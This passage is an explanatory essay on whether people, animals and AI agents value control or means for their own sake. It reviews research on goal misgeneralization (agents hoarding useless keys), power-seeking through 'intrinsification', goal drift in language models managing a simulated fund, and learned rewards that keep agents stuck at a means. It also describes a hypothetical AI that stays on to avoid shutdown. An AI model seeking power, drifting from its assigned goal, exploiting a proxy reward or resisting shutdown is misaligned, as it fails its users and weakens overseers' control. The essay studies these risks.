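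Mistry and Liljeholm add that people may dislike having no choice for other reasons. They may get annoyed when the computer picks an option they didn't want, or pay less attention. *Sense of agency and decision making*, a review, describes an experiment that gives a further reason for doubt. People liked cues they had chosen better than cues the computer had chosen, but only when the cues led to gains rather than losses. If choosing were a reward in itself, we might expect it to make losses a little more bearable too. The result fits better with the view that people like control because of what it gets them, although the review considers the evidence thin.

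Other animals, like people, prefer having a choice even when it takes more effort and brings no better outcome, according to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*. In an experiment that Catania and Sagvolden reported in 1980, pigeons tended to prefer a situation with several working keys to one with a single working key, although they got the same food in both. This shows that the preference doesn't depend on human culture or reasoning, but it could still be learned, because a pigeon that has looked for food before may have learned that a second source is useful when the first runs out. The review suggests that choice has some inborn appeal, which learning then strengthens whenever an animal's own action leads to something it wants.

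### What do people count as control?

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, found that people disagree about which situations give them more control. We might expect them to agree if everyone inherited the same drive for empowerment.

The researchers distinguish between having many actions, having many places you can reach for certain, and having many places you might reach. Suppose you are in the middle square of a three-by-three grid, and a gold coin will appear on one of the eight squares around you before you move. You have a choice of two moves. In one room, each move always takes you to one particular square, so you can reach two squares for certain. In another room, each move takes you to one of two squares at random, so you might reach any of four, with a 50 percent chance for each. Your chance of getting the coin is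 1 in 4 in both rooms.

In the experiment, 71 people made 132 choices between rooms like these. The researchers fitted a measure of empowerment with an adjustable setting, which determined whether it gave more weight to certainty or to possibility. This measure best described 50 participants, about two-thirds of whom leaned toward possibility and the rest toward certainty. Another 17 seemed just to count the available actions, and the other four fitted neither description.

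People who felt in charge of their own lives tended to prefer possibility. This preference could come from their genes or from what they had learned about how often things work out. Cannell's view is compatible with this variation, just as it is with inherited differences in status-seeking. But the participants were choosing rooms in which to collect gold, so the experiment can't show whether they would want control that gained them nothing.

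### Making new things in a game

People play many video games without any outside reward, so games are a better place to look for an interest in control for its own sake. Players of *Little Alchemy 2* start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them in pairs to create up to 720 things. Some are much more useful than others for making more. Combining clay with life makes a human, which can lead to 83 more things, while combining space with life makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO.

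Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 4.7 million combinations of elements that 29,493 players tried. They calculated an empowerment value for each combination by estimating how likely it was to work, what it would make and how many further things the result could lead to. They compared each combination a player chose with a random alternative available to that player. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 in predicting these choices, compared with 0.22 for a preference for less-used elements. Players were also more likely to continue after making things with many uses.

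Part of the effect arose because players chose combinations that were likely to work. When the researchers compared successful combinations only with other successful ones, and failures only with failures, the weight of empowerment fell to 0.08, which was small but still clearly above zero.

The researchers then made two simpler versions of the game, which shared the same rules for combining elements. In one, 97 people saw normal names and pictures. In the other, 98 people saw scrambled pictures with names such as "Vode" and "Flut". Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the normal version and −0.05 in the scrambled one. A preference for less-used elements had a weight of 0.09 in both.

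This supports Byrnes's argument about the lock pick, because players could pursue empowering things only when they already knew enough to guess which ones were empowering. It doesn't refute Cannell, who says the drive works from whatever a person knows. The results-only view also explains the players' choices easily, since a player who wants to make many things has a reason to make a human first. An experimenter could test that view by telling players that their next combination will be the last. Players who want a human only for the things it leads to should then stop preferring it to an alien.

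*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, by Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, compares children with adults in the same game and describes the children as driven by uncertainty. This might be because an interest in empowerment develops with age, or because children know less about what can be combined.

A newer study used a richer game, in which players collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. In both groups, the people who discovered most also had the highest empowerment scores.

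This correlation is hard to interpret because of how Lidayan and colleagues calculated the score. They based it on what each player had tried, treated untried actions as giving little control, and added up the results over every situation. Someone who tried more things would therefore tend to score higher, even if they were only curious or wanted to build a better pickaxe. The study shows that good explorers gain control, which we would expect under all three positions.

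### Babies who make things move

Babies provide better evidence because they have had less time to learn that control is useful. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several classic experiments. In one, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that the mobile moved when the baby kicked. Babies as young as three months learned to make it move.

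In similar experiments, babies smiled and cooed when their own actions moved the mobile, but not when it moved independently of them. They also kept kicking or turning their heads after they had almost stopped looking at it, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked. Rovee-Collier concluded that control itself, rather than the sight of the moving mobile, seemed to have become the reward.

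In a more recent experiment, babies alternated between kicking to move a mobile and lying still. The pauses gave them less movement to watch but showed them more clearly what their kicks did. Curiosity alone would explain this, but it should fade once a baby knows how the mobile works, so the babies who kept kicking with only a glance at it seem to have liked the control as well.

These experiments are the best evidence for Cannell's view. Mobiles are far too recent for evolution to have given babies a wish to move them, and they provide no food or comfort. Byrnes could reply that babies have an inborn drive to practise kicking, or to notice what follows their own movements, but not one for every kind of control. The results are harder to reconcile with the results-only view, though they don't quite refute it. Even a three-month-old has cried for milk several hundred times, and may have learned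 that good things happen when the world responds. If so, babies whose parents respond less reliably should be less interested in the mobile.

Yiu and colleagues also tested 80 older children, aged five to ten, and 120 adults. They showed them three machines that made stars. One always made stars of the same size, one made stars of random sizes, and one let the user choose the size. The participants then said which machine they would keep to make new things for work, and which they would keep if they could simply be given more things to play with.

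| Chose the machine that let them control the size | For work | For play |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 49% | 31% |
| Adults | 75% | 59% |

If the children had chosen at random among the three machines, about 33 percent would have picked each one. The children therefore preferred control when they had a job to do and showed no preference when they were going to play. A general drive for control should be strongest in play, when there is nothing else to gain, so this finding favours the view that children value control for its results.

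The evidence is not strong, though. In the question about play, somebody else would be giving the children things, so they may have thought that control would not matter. Many of them may also not have understood the machines well enough to know which one gave them control, and they couldn't prefer it without knowing that. When the researchers asked for an extra-small star, only 46 percent of the children used the right slot.

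### Learned helplessness, revised

In the 1960s, Seligman and Maier found that dogs given shocks they could not escape later failed to escape shocks even when they could. In each pair of dogs they studied, one could stop each shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other received the same shocks but could not stop them, and only this dog tended to become passive. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness because they thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. Mistry and Liljeholm note that people likewise solved fewer anagrams after working on unsolvable problems.

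Fifty years later, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they argue that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that the animal learns that it has control. In rats, long series of shocks activate a group of brainstem neurons that release serotonin, which makes the rats anxious and passive. If a rat can stop the shocks, a circuit that includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those neurons.

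When researchers temporarily silenced this part of the cortex, rats still learned to turn a wheel to stop the shocks, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had never had a wheel. When researchers activated it in rats that had no control over the shocks, those rats did not become passive. Rats that had once been able to stop shocks were also less passive after later shocks they couldn't stop.

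Both animals in a pair received the same shocks, yet they behaved differently afterwards. This is a problem for at least the simplest form of the view that control matters only through its results. The rats with the silenced cortex also show that an animal can learn an effective action without registering that it has control.

It is less clear whether the revised account favours Cannell or Byrnes. The circuit that detects control seems like part of Cannell's general drive, because it responds when a rat stops a shock by turning a wheel, which its ancestors never did. But the experiments are about harm, so the circuit might instead be one of Byrnes's specific mechanisms, which evolved for dealing with threats. Detecting control also doesn't imply wanting it, since a rat could benefit from a working wheel without preferring a cage that has one.

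The account suggests that the ability to detect control is inborn, while the expectation of having it comes from experience. Two people could inherit the same circuit, yet one could grow up expecting little control because nothing they did as a child made much difference.

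## Do artificial agents come to value means they were never rewarded for?

AI programs are easier to study than babies because their designers choose the reward. If designers reward a program only for opening chests and it also seeks keys, they can rule out an inborn desire for keys. Either the program works out each time that a key will help, or training has given it a tendency to seek keys whether or not they help.

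Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because they first learn from a huge amount of human writing. Much of it is about people who want keys, money and power, so the models could pick up these wants without being rewarded for them.

### From money to power

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues warned of what they call motivation drift. They argue that in people, anything that predicts a reward becomes rewarding too, which is how we learn that money is worth pursuing. This makes us flexible, but it also leads people to pursue wealth, redecorate their homes and collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. An AI system that formed new goals by association could likewise end up with goals its designers never chose.

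Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call the change of an instrumental goal into a terminal one "intrinsification". They think it happens with money, which is paired with buying things so often that getting money comes to trigger the brain's reward signal by itself. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever tends to come before reward. If having more power regularly coincided with completing its tasks, an AI system might come to pursue power in general, including forms that didn't help with those tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their discussion of changing goals as the most speculative part of their paper.

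The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite experiments in which receiving money activated the brain's reward system, as pleasant tastes do. But as we have seen, money wanted purely as a means should also activate it, and people soon lose interest in a currency that buys nothing. The human evidence therefore supports the idea that an AI system could learn a preference for power that outlasts particular uses of it, but doesn't show that the system would still want power after long experience of its being useless.

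Ngo and colleagues raise a similar worry without relying on claims about the brain. They expect training to strengthen the goals that are most consistently associated with reward, and acquiring resources could be one of them.

Developers can usually break a misleading link between a goal and reward by making the training tasks more varied. An agent that has learned to run to the right because the prize was always there will stop if the prize moves around. But variety can't easily break the link between resources and reward, because resources are useful for most tasks. Ngo and colleagues add that the link needn't be perfect, since a system could learn to want resources in general, with narrow exceptions for the few kinds of task in which resources had never helped.

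Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of systems that keep learning while people use them, since a system that stopped changing after training couldn't acquire new goals in this way. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that learning stops when training does. A preference acquired during training could then last indefinitely, because no further experience could correct it. The traveller whose shops closed lost most of her liking for coins in ten days, but only because she was still learning. If her stored values had frozen at 0.9, she would have kept choosing coins over bread for the rest of her life.

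Continued learning helps only if the correction comes in time. Ngo and colleagues mention an agent studied by Shah and colleagues that had learned to chop trees. It chopped down every tree before it learned to leave some standing so that more would grow.

### Why not work it out each time?

A capable planner shouldn't need to value power for its own sake, because it can work out what each task requires. It can get a faster computer if it needs one to design a bridge, then see that it doesn't need one to proofread a letter. In the worm simulations described earlier, a bonus for novelty stopped helping once the agent could plan all the way to the food. Intrinsification may be a weakness of limited systems, and may matter less as AI systems get better at planning.

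Herd and colleagues consider something like this as a cure. Designers would give a system fixed goals and prevent anything that merely predicts success from becoming a goal. The system would have to predict the results of every decision from scratch. They then explain why this might not work.

Working out the full consequences of every option can take too much computation, as in chess. A task with 20 steps and ten options at each has 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to check. Looking three steps ahead and then consulting a stored estimate leaves only 1,000 sequences. A system also has to decide what to think about, and it can't work out the full consequences of every line of thought before starting on it. Herd and colleagues therefore suggest using stored values to guide the system's thoughts and full prediction to check its actions.

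A learned liking for power could still influence a system of this kind. Suppose a hospital asks it to speed up appointments, and most of the plans it generates start by getting access to more of the hospital's records. The check would reject plans that don't speed up appointments. But it would pass a plan that did, even one that involved far more access than the job required, unless the system's goals also penalized unnecessary access.

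Another weakness of fixed goals is that a system may misinterpret them as its understanding of the world changes. Herd and colleagues borrow the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make diamond. The goal describes diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms, and the system may misinterpret that description once it learns what atoms consist of. People seem to cope better with such changes. Someone who helped the poor because God commanded it may keep helping after losing their faith, because they have come to value helping for its own sake. This is also intrinsification, of a kind most people would welcome.

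The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a mind's goals are separate from its abilities. In the argument about planners, a system's goal is separate from its planning engine, so training can improve the engine without changing the goal. Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness. In a "messy" system, the goals are mixed up with the habits, tastes and patterns of attention that make the system good at its work.

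Carlsmith imagines an altruist with no interest in bricks who agrees to stack them in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, strengthening whatever led to better stacking than expected and weakening whatever led to worse. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist would come out unchanged except for being better at stacking. The training might well make the altruist love fine brickwork and be horrified by crooked bricks.

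In another example, an animal rights activist attached to a similar machine works for decades on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Carlsmith suspects that the activist would become less sensitive to the animals nearby but might still donate the money.

These are thought experiments, and Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be. The machine also rewards stacking directly, so bricks are a means only from the altruist's point of view. The example doesn't show that value would spread to something the machine never rewarded. But it makes it harder to believe that developers could train a system to be excellent at getting resources without affecting how much it wants them. A system with that skill would notice chances to get resources and think of them early, which are also signs of wanting something.

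Ngo and colleagues define a goal as an outcome that a system consistently acts to bring about. In a note, they mention a strict reading, under which an outcome counts as a goal only if the system pursues it even when it isn't useful for anything else. Checking whether a system does this amounts to a devaluation test, which several experiments have come close to.

### Hoarding keys

Agents do learn to use means that nobody rewarded. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which agents played hide and seek among movable objects. The hiders were rewarded only for staying hidden, yet they learned to build shelters. Shelters were useful in that game, so the experiment can't show whether the hiders would have kept building shelters that didn't help them.

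The key-hoarding experiment from the first section comes closer. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play the game from pictures of a maze. The agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

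In the test, the agent usually collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys could open nothing and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen. This suggests that the agent had not learned what keys were for.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn as a goal because there were more occasions to do it. Collecting a key had also never been a mistake during training, so the agent had no experience from which to learn that a key could be useless.

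The agent's behaviour doesn't prove that keys had acquired a high learned value. Agents of this type have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic stores the learned values, and the actor learns from them. The actor's choices can conflict with those values, as the researchers found in a different game, in which the agent had to reach a coin that was always beside a wall at the right-hand end.

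In that game, the critic's estimates were high near the end of the level and hardly changed when the researchers removed the coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, although its critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right instead of stopping at the wall that the critic had learned to value. Similarly, the agent that hoarded keys may have had a habit of collecting them that went beyond any value its critic gave them. Predicting such an agent's behaviour would require examining the actor as well as the critic.

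### How much experience would correct it?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how many training mazes need surplus keys to prevent agents from hoarding them. They rebuilt the game so that most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, then mixed in some with ten keys and three chests. Under ordinary training, the agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10 percent of the mazes had more keys than chests. In another of their games, 1 percent corrective examples was enough, and in Langosco and colleagues' coin game it took 2 percent.

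An agent can ignore the unusual mazes because they hardly affect its average score. Suppose the best possible score in any maze is 1, and collecting useless keys lowers it to 0.7. If 5 percent of the mazes have spare keys, always hoarding lowers the agent's average score by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Training rarely produces a perfect agent, so it may well stop with an error of that size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if scores run from 0 to 1 and the share of unusual mazes is no larger than the error allowed in training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as good enough.

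Resources could create the same difficulty on a larger scale. If getting more data helped with 95 percent of a system's training tasks, the other 5 percent might not be enough to teach it when not to get more. We can't assume the 10 percent figure from a small maze applies here, because the threshold will depend on how much the mistake hurts performance and how easily the system can tell the two kinds of task apart.

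Designers can do better by choosing training tasks deliberately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that search for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, then train it more on those. An agent that hoards keys falls well short in mazes with spare keys, so it should get more practice on the mazes that expose its mistake. When a separate program calculated the best possible score, the most flexible method produced agents that avoided the mistake in every game. It succeeded even when only one maze in 100,000 initially exposed the mistake.

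The method did much worse when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results, and in the keys game it did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom does well by chance in a maze with few chests, so its past results gave little sign that it could have done better. For many real tasks, such as running a company or designing a drug, nobody knows the best possible result.

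Neither study tests for a general taste for resources, because keys never helped the agents with a variety of goals.

### Do early goals survive later training?

Developers usually train an AI system in stages, so a preference learned in one stage would have to survive the next. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 298 agents in simple mazes. Their main analysis of preferences covers 108 of the agents. Twelve learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. The other 96 started as copies of those twelve and then learned to reach an object in a second stage.

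Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had met in training. Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, yet its choices were largely predictable. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to set the scores, the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

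Features of the first object also remained attractive after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. The model Brown and Young fitted to their results may explain this. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the total reaches a target, say 2.

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
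|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, red and cross keep their values because neither appears in the second stage. In the third row, the diamond gains only half as much as before, because red already accounts for part of the total. Brown and Young found both patterns in their agents. The second pattern resembles the blocking that experimenters have found in rats.

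The full model also allows the network to learn some features faster than others. Shapes generally had more influence than colours, which is typical of such networks. The order of training sometimes strongly affected an agent's final preferences, but a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and no agent went through more than two stages.

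The experiment shows that an agent can keep pursuing something after training stops rewarding it, which is the second half of what intrinsification requires. It doesn't show a means becoming an end, because the red cross had been the agent's rewarded goal. If an early stage of training did give a system a liking for resources, a later stage that never involved resources might leave that liking in place. To remove it, developers would have to include tasks in which resources were available but useless.

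### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a similar problem in text. The model could see a whole grid, with a letter or symbol for each square, and had to move to a goal one step at a time. In one version, it needed a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time.

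The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. However, only about 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal. An agent that made mistakes at random would also make many of them in the key's direction, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring it closer to any given square. The model also picked up the key automatically if it stepped on that square, so some pickups could have been accidental.

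In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 percent we would expect if it had no preference between the paths. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs with the key and 76 percent without it, but with 100 pairs of runs, that difference is too small to mean much.

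Some of the mistakes may have come from the model representing the grid inaccurately. In separate tests on ordinary grids, Arghal and colleagues used the model's internal activity to reconstruct roughly where it represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 58 percent of its wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched this reconstruction. But an inaccurate representation doesn't obviously explain why the model would favour a path with a key on it.

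Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. It could have formed this association without ever being rewarded for picking up a key. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in human writing, and in stories and game guides, people who find a key nearly always take it. A model that has learned this pattern may move towards a key because that is how such texts usually continue. This is closer to the child who copies a parent's tastes than to the chimpanzee who has bought grapes with chips.

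The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant. A person who reads about keys in the rules of a game might reasonably assume that keys matter.

We could partly separate these explanations by giving the key a made-up name and describing what it does. Most of the model's attraction to the key should disappear if it came from what people write about keys, but should remain if the model had learned through reinforcement that objects which open things are worth having.

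Two older results that Ngo and colleagues cite have similar problems. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models, and models with more reinforcement learning, expressed a greater desire for goals such as acquiring resources and preserving their own goals. But a model can produce sentences about wanting resources by imitating what people and fictional robots say. Pan and colleagues found in 2023 that, in text-based games, models trained to maximise their score sought power most. Power may well have helped them score, so the result doesn't show that they would have kept seeking it after it stopped helping.

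### Told to chase profit for a while

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of intrinsification in language models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, trading shares every quarter. Its instructions gave it a lasting goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but told it to maximise profits first as a temporary step towards that goal. In one example, it was to switch back to the lasting goal when the fund's assets passed $5 billion.

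The model had to check the fund's assets against the target and, once they had passed it, return to cutting emissions. By then, more than 95 percent of the fund was in shares chosen for profit. The model's explicit instructions were to sell the shares of high-emission companies at this point.

Arike and colleagues compared each run with one in which the model had pursued low emissions from the start. If that comparison model put 80 percent of its available money into low-emission shares, and a model returning from a phase of pursuing profit put in only 60 percent, the returning model would get a drift score of 0.2. A separate score measured how far the model had failed to sell its old shares.

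All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, although some drifted much more than others. The best performer, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), even in the hardest setting. The models all date from 2024, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the effect.

The models pursued profit as a means and some failed to stop, which superficially resembles intrinsification. But nobody rewarded them during the simulation, and their networks didn't change. Arike and colleagues found that drift went along with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the conversation. If a model's record shows it buying profitable shares quarter after quarter, the obvious continuation is to buy more.

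Drift of this kind should disappear when the conversation ends. If the same model is asked to cut emissions in a new conversation, it will have no record of profitable trades to copy. A preference from training would be part of the network, so it could appear in every new conversation and every copy of the model, even copies never asked to make a profit. Starting a new conversation is therefore a simple way to tell the two apart.

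The distinction may do little to reassure the fund's owners, because an agent that works for weeks in one long conversation can do a good deal of damage before anyone clears the conversation. Drift could also become permanent if developers trained a later model on records like these without removing the mistakes. But the distinction affects the remedy, since a reminder or a fresh start may be enough to stop drift within a conversation, whereas removing a preference from the network would require more training.

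Another test by Arike and colleagues gives some evidence against a general taste for money. They left out the temporary phase and instead sent the models emails and news stories that pushed them towards the opposite goal. Models instructed to cut emissions had drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37, while models instructed to maximise profits drifted much further, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93.

These models were easier to push away from profit than towards it, the opposite of what we would expect if training had given them a strong pull towards profit. The messages about emissions may have been more persuasive, or the models may have learned from their developers to sound responsible. Telling the models firmly to pursue only their assigned goal reduced the drift in both directions.

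### Testing for a general taste for resources

A better test would vary how useful a resource had been during training and keep everything else the same. Researchers could train one group of agents on several hundred different tasks, and getting extra computing time first would help with most of them. A second group would do the same tasks but start each one with all the computing time it could use. Both groups would then face new tasks in which extra computing time was useless and getting it carried a small penalty.

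If only the first group kept giving something up for extra time, we could rule out copying from human writing as the explanation, because both groups would have started from the same model. Telling the agents plainly that the extra time was useless would help rule out the possibility that they mistakenly planned to use it. The researchers could also vary the share of training tasks in which extra time had helped. If agents learn an average over their tasks, like the traveller with her coin, extra time should attract them more as that share increases.

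The preference would count as a general taste for resources only if it extended to things the agents had not learned to collect, such as storage space or wider permissions. An agent that hoarded only computing time would have a narrow preference, like the agent that hoarded keys.

The last step would be to resume training on tasks where the extra computing time never helps, and measure how many tasks it takes for the preference to fade. It would be surprising if it never faded, since the designers never rewarded computing time.

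## What goes wrong when an AI system takes people's means for their ends?

The agents in the previous section kept pursuing means that had once been useful to them. An AI system can make a similar mistake about people's goals, because most of what people choose is a means to something else.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice fits both explanations. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but if she just wants to be healthy, it would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

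If a scheduling assistant watches a nurse accept extra shifts and concludes that she likes the shifts themselves, it may fill her weekends with them. Some people also earn more than they can use, and an assistant that learned from their habits could keep making money for them long after more money had stopped doing them any good.

### How a small mistake can lead to the worst result

We might expect a small mistake about someone's ends to do only a little harm. An assistant that overvalues useful steps should at least take those steps. Marklund and colleagues show that this can be badly wrong, using a world with three states:

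- In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0. It can stay there or try to move on to the means, which works with probability ε (epsilon) at each step.
- At the means, it gets −1. It can stay there or move on to the end.
- At the end, it gets a large reward, M, and then always goes back to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01, so the agent waits an average of 100 steps in the common state. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. No plan earns more. The worst plan is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

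Now suppose the agent has learned a proxy, an estimate of the person's reward, that is correct except that it assigns the means a reward of 5 instead of −1.

| Plan | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round the cycle | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the means | 5 | −1 |

The agent stays at the means, where the proxy gives it 5 at every step, even though the proxy gives it 100 for reaching the end. Collecting the 100 would require another long wait, during which it would miss out on the 5 per step. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 at the means, which is less than 1 percent of the reward at the end, is enough to keep it there.

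Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error conflation of reward and value. In its simplest form, their definition is

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

- r is the person's true reward for each state, and r̂ ("r-hat") is the proxy that the agent maximises.
- V* is the value of each state, meaning how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to collect from there if it follows the best plan.
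- β (beta) is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1.

The full definition also allows for adding a constant to the proxy or multiplying it by a positive number, because neither changes which plan is best.

In the example, being at the means is worth about 97 more than being in the common state, because it saves the agent a wait of 100 steps that would each cost it 0.97. Mixing even a little of this value into the reward makes the means look much better than it is:

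| | Common state | Means | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value, compared with the common state | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Proxy with a β of about 0.06 | 0 | 5 | 99.9 |

So the proxy in the example is about 94 percent reward and 6 percent value. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.02 would be enough to keep the agent at the means.

The main theorem generalises this to any degree of conflation, however slight. If the proxy conflates reward and value at least that much, then once M is large enough and ε small enough, every plan that is optimal under the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step. A larger M makes it more valuable to be at the means, so the same β adds more to the proxy there. A smaller ε lengthens the wait after each visit to the end.

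### Why learning from choices causes this

A designer can conflate reward and value by hand, by adding bonuses for useful steps that aren't of the safe, potential-based kind described earlier.

Marklund and colleagues are more interested in rewards that a system learns from people. In a common method, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, people say which of two short clips of an agent's behaviour they prefer. An algorithm then searches for the reward function that best explains their choices, assuming that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward.

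But people also care about how a clip ends. Someone comparing two clips of a chess program will prefer the one that ends in a winning position, even if neither clip shows a win. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state.

Suppose two clips start in the common state, and one ends at the means while the other ends where it began. The shared start cancels out, and the person prefers the clip that ends at the means because that state is worth 97 more to them than the common state. The algorithm's model of the person doesn't include value, so it fits the choice by assigning the means a higher reward.

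With unlimited data, the algorithm would learn a reward exactly 97 higher. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). If we set the common state's reward to 0, an agent with this learned reward gets about 97 per step for staying at the means and only about 2 for going round the cycle.

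A further theorem shows that, with an average wait of 100 steps, the learned reward leads to the worst possible plan whenever M is above about 1.01. The cycle is only worth doing if M is above 1, so in this world the method fails for almost every value of M that makes the cycle worthwhile.

This argument does not assume that people are irrational. They know what the means is good for and choose sensibly, but the algorithm wrongly infers that they value it for its own sake.

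Longer clips help a little, because they contain more of the actual rewards. The algorithm then learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, but in the three-state world even a small share of value can be enough to cause the problem. An algorithm with a better model of how people choose might separate the two. Marklund and colleagues think future systems may be designed to do this, but doubt they would do it perfectly.

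Knox and colleagues studied a related mistake that is harmless in principle. Suppose the algorithm learned how much worse each action is than the best one available, and the agent treated these numbers as its reward. Staying at the means would then score −1.97 and moving on would score 0, so the agent would move on. But in their tests, agents whose learned numbers were only approximately right did poorly.

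### When the mistake is severe

Conflating means with ends is so harmful in the three-state world because the agent can't often visit the end, which is very rewarding, but can stay as long as it likes at the means, which is valuable but unrewarding.

Changing either property removes the problem. If the agent spent only one step in the common state, the cycle would take three steps and earn an average of 35 per step under the proxy, so the agent would choose the cycle over staying at the means for 5 per step. If the agent couldn't stay at the means, it could collect the 5 only on its way to the end.

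Savings fit this pattern closely. They are valuable for what they can buy, they give little pleasure by themselves, and people can keep them for decades. Many things people save for, such as a wedding or a long trip, happen rarely.

Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play video games using rewards learned from people, and some agents made something like this mistake. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The top rung was always available, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

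Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to go one minute without washing their hands, then gradually lengthen the time. If the AI learned its reward from transcripts of good therapy, it might be rewarded for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by asking for one minute again and again.

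In their strangest example, people want an AI system to shut itself down, and it has learned to treat steps toward shutdown as rewarding. It might then stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. This differs from the usual argument about shutdown because the system's reason for staying on would come from people wanting it to shut down.

These last two cases are hypothetical, and a company would presumably notice a therapist that never made progress. Marklund and colleagues point out that fixing each case as it appears would leave the underlying fault in place. They also admit that their main theorem covers only the three-state world, and they leave a more general one to future work. Their definition of conflation, they add, is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. So the theorems show that a slight confusion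 can be disastrous, but not how often it is.

### Should an AI just give people more options?

Jacob Cannell, who thinks people are born with a drive for empowerment, proposes that AI systems deliberately pursue people's means. Under his proposal, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of what people value, because it only has to empower them by making them healthier, richer, better informed and more able to do whatever they choose.

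The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost every aim requires certain means. A plan that gives you more of those means is therefore also a good plan for your long-term aims. Cannell adds that people's values change over time, so an AI that relied on a detailed model of those values would make larger and larger errors. Cannell also thinks the values that conflict most with empowerment are the most likely to change.

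This would avoid the problem with Alice's vegetables, since the AI would not have to guess why she chose them. But critics quickly raised a problem much like the one in the three-state world. An AI whose goal is for you to have resources has no reason to favor your spending them, because every dinner or holiday you pay for leaves you a little poorer.

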